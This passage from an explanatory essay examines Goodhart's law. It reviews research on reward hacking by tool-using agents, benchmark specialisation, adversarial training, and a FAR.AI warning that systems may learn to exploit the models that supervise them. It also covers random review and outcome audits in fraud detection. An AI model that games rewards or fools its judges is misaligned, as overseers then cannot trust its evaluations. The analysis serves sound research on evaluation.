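Wang and Huang also propose an index to predict which qualities will get too much effort. According to the paper, a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the evaluation gives it less weight than it deserves. The example contradicts this, because the agent still spends 78 hours on the measured quality, well above the ideal 50, when the evaluation's weight on it drops from 1 to 0.9. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on its weight relative to the weights of the other qualities.

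They also argue that reward hacking grows without bound as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. With 10 tools there are up to 55 things to check, and with 100 tools up to 5,050. It is plausible that evaluators will therefore cover a shrinking share, but in their model this doesn't always mean a larger loss. If the example had many qualities, the agent would lose 5% of the total value when the evaluation covered half of them, and only 0.5% when it covered one in a hundred, because so few measured qualities would be competing for its effort. The loss could be larger if the evaluation put more weight on those few.

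#### Developers who specialise in the test

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, study a similar shift by AI developers. When an evaluator publishes its list of tasks, developers have a reason to train for those tasks and neglect others that matter to society, even if no test questions leak. If a model gets better at English multiple-choice questions, its higher score is accurate, but people may read the score as a measure of general ability.

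The researchers, at Stanford and Harvard, model this as a game in which the evaluator and the developer each know only some of the tasks that matter. They prove that no fixed, published list of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society if it leaves out a relevant one. They propose drawing the test at random from a hidden list, so that a developer does best by training for everything it thinks might come up.

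Randomisation can therefore encourage work on tasks the evaluator has never thought of, provided the developer believes the evaluator might test them. Truong and colleagues give an upper bound of 4B × d on society's loss. B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task, and d, between 0 and 1, is the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' real importance. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only when d is below a quarter.

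Each test also reveals something about the hidden list. With 400 tasks in total and eight in each test, the corresponding bound stops being informative after about 17 tests. Smaller tests reveal less about the list but give noisier scores.

Truong and colleagues simulated the game with 400 tasks and eight skills derived from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. The evaluator knew about only four of the skills. When the evaluator never corrected its list, the loss kept growing over repeated tests. When it regularly found and filled gaps, the loss rose and then declined. The results were worst when the evaluator published everything and rarely updated it, which they note is how many benchmarks work. The developers in the simulation were mathematical models, so the study shows what incentives could do rather than how much real companies specialise.

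### Whether adversarial training can overcome Goodhart's law

Some people argue that adversarial training can, in principle, overcome Goodhart's law because the law applies only to a fixed target. On this view, a system whose target is the outcome of a contest with adapting opponents can't rely on one trick for long, because the opponents will look for cases where it fails. They don't have to improve the metric steadily, as long as they keep finding failures until the easiest way to score well is to do the task properly.

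The argument works best for repeatable errors that a search can find and a judge can recognise. The repair loops for agent benchmarks are a modest example, since they removed many exploits while still passing most legitimate work.

Training a system against an adversary assumes a lot about the adversary, which has to find the failures that matter despite its blind spots and keep up with the system being trained. In a comment on *The Goodhart Game* (John_Maxwell, 2019), Charlie Steiner objected that each training example requires training another model, which needs examples of its own, so the method would always lag behind the most advanced systems. That is a fair worry about adversaries that need training, but it seems too pessimistic about those that need only instructions.

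The assumption about the judge is more demanding. If a perfect attacker found every disagreement between the metric and the judge, and developers corrected the metric each time, the finished metric would match the judge's verdicts on everything. If the judge doesn't consider the strength of nails, the metric won't measure it either. The judge's verdicts are also a stand-in for the goal, and though they may be much better than the original metric, they can have gaps of their own.

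A machine-learning system used as a judge may also be exploitable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that training schemes fail if the main system learns to exploit the helper systems that supervise it. Its admittedly subjective ratings of this risk are high for RLHF and low to medium for auditing tools such as adversarial tests. The difference makes sense because training rewards a system each time it fools its judge, whereas audit results need not be used in training.

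Even a perfect attacker and judge would miss some distortions if they examined only individual outputs. The lucky test result, the 85 missed frauds and the 80 hours on one quality all come from how people select cases or divide effort. To detect these problems, the judge would need information about the cases people didn't select and the work they didn't do.

### Checks that don't need an attacker

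Each of these distortions calls for a comparison with something outside the metric.

| Distortion | Check | What to compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lucky high scores | Held-out measure | The winner's original score and a new, independent one |
| Selective reporting | Test plan published in advance | The planned results and the reported ones |
| Missing labels | Random review | Flagged cases and a random sample of the others |
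| Omitted goals | Outcome audit | Scores and what happened to the people affected |
| Changes caused by using the metric | Field trial | Results in random groups with and without the metric |

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to select requests for advance benefit payments that look suspicious. Staff review them together with a random control group, without knowing which requests the model chose. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model was around three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk in 2024/25.

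This is good evidence that the model selects better than chance, but it doesn't show how much fraud the model stops. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024/25 was between £0 and £60 million, and told MPs that it can't be more precise because it has no formal random enquiry programme for advances. The control group is also limited because the reviewer's decision serves as the outcome, so a fraud that deceives the reviewer counts as an honest request.

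Random review needs large samples when fraud is rare. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking the quality of a company's content, estimates missed cases by weighting each reviewed item by the inverse of its chance of review. Suppose a bank confirms 95 frauds among its alerts, then reviews a random 1,000 of 100,000 other payments and finds two more. Each reviewed payment represents 100, so the best estimate is 200 missed frauds, which would mean the bank catches 32% of all fraud. But two frauds in the sample are consistent with about 24 to 722 missed frauds, so the share the bank catches could be anywhere from 12% to 80%.

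Review results also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past reviews alone can't establish how risky today's automatic decisions are. Until the outcomes arrive, the records are consistent with every newly approved payment being honest and with every one being fraudulent. A bank therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the risk can change. If the reviews are four weeks old on average and the bank allows for a change of 0.1 percentage points a week, it should add 0.4 points to its estimate of the risk. In Deng's simulations, too few reviews delayed automation, while too many used up the staff time that automation was supposed to save.

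Outcome audits are the best way to find a goal that nobody thought to measure. Truong and colleagues suggest collecting reports of failures from users and checking systematically which languages and types of reasoning a benchmark leaves out. Failure reports work only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the system, and the buyer of a weak nail, for example, may not notice the defect for years.

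A field trial is the most direct test of what happens when people start using a metric. A company could introduce a new metric for randomly chosen teams, leave the others as they were, and measure the goal itself the same way in both groups. The trial would need to run long enough for people to learn what the metric rewards and shift their effort towards it.
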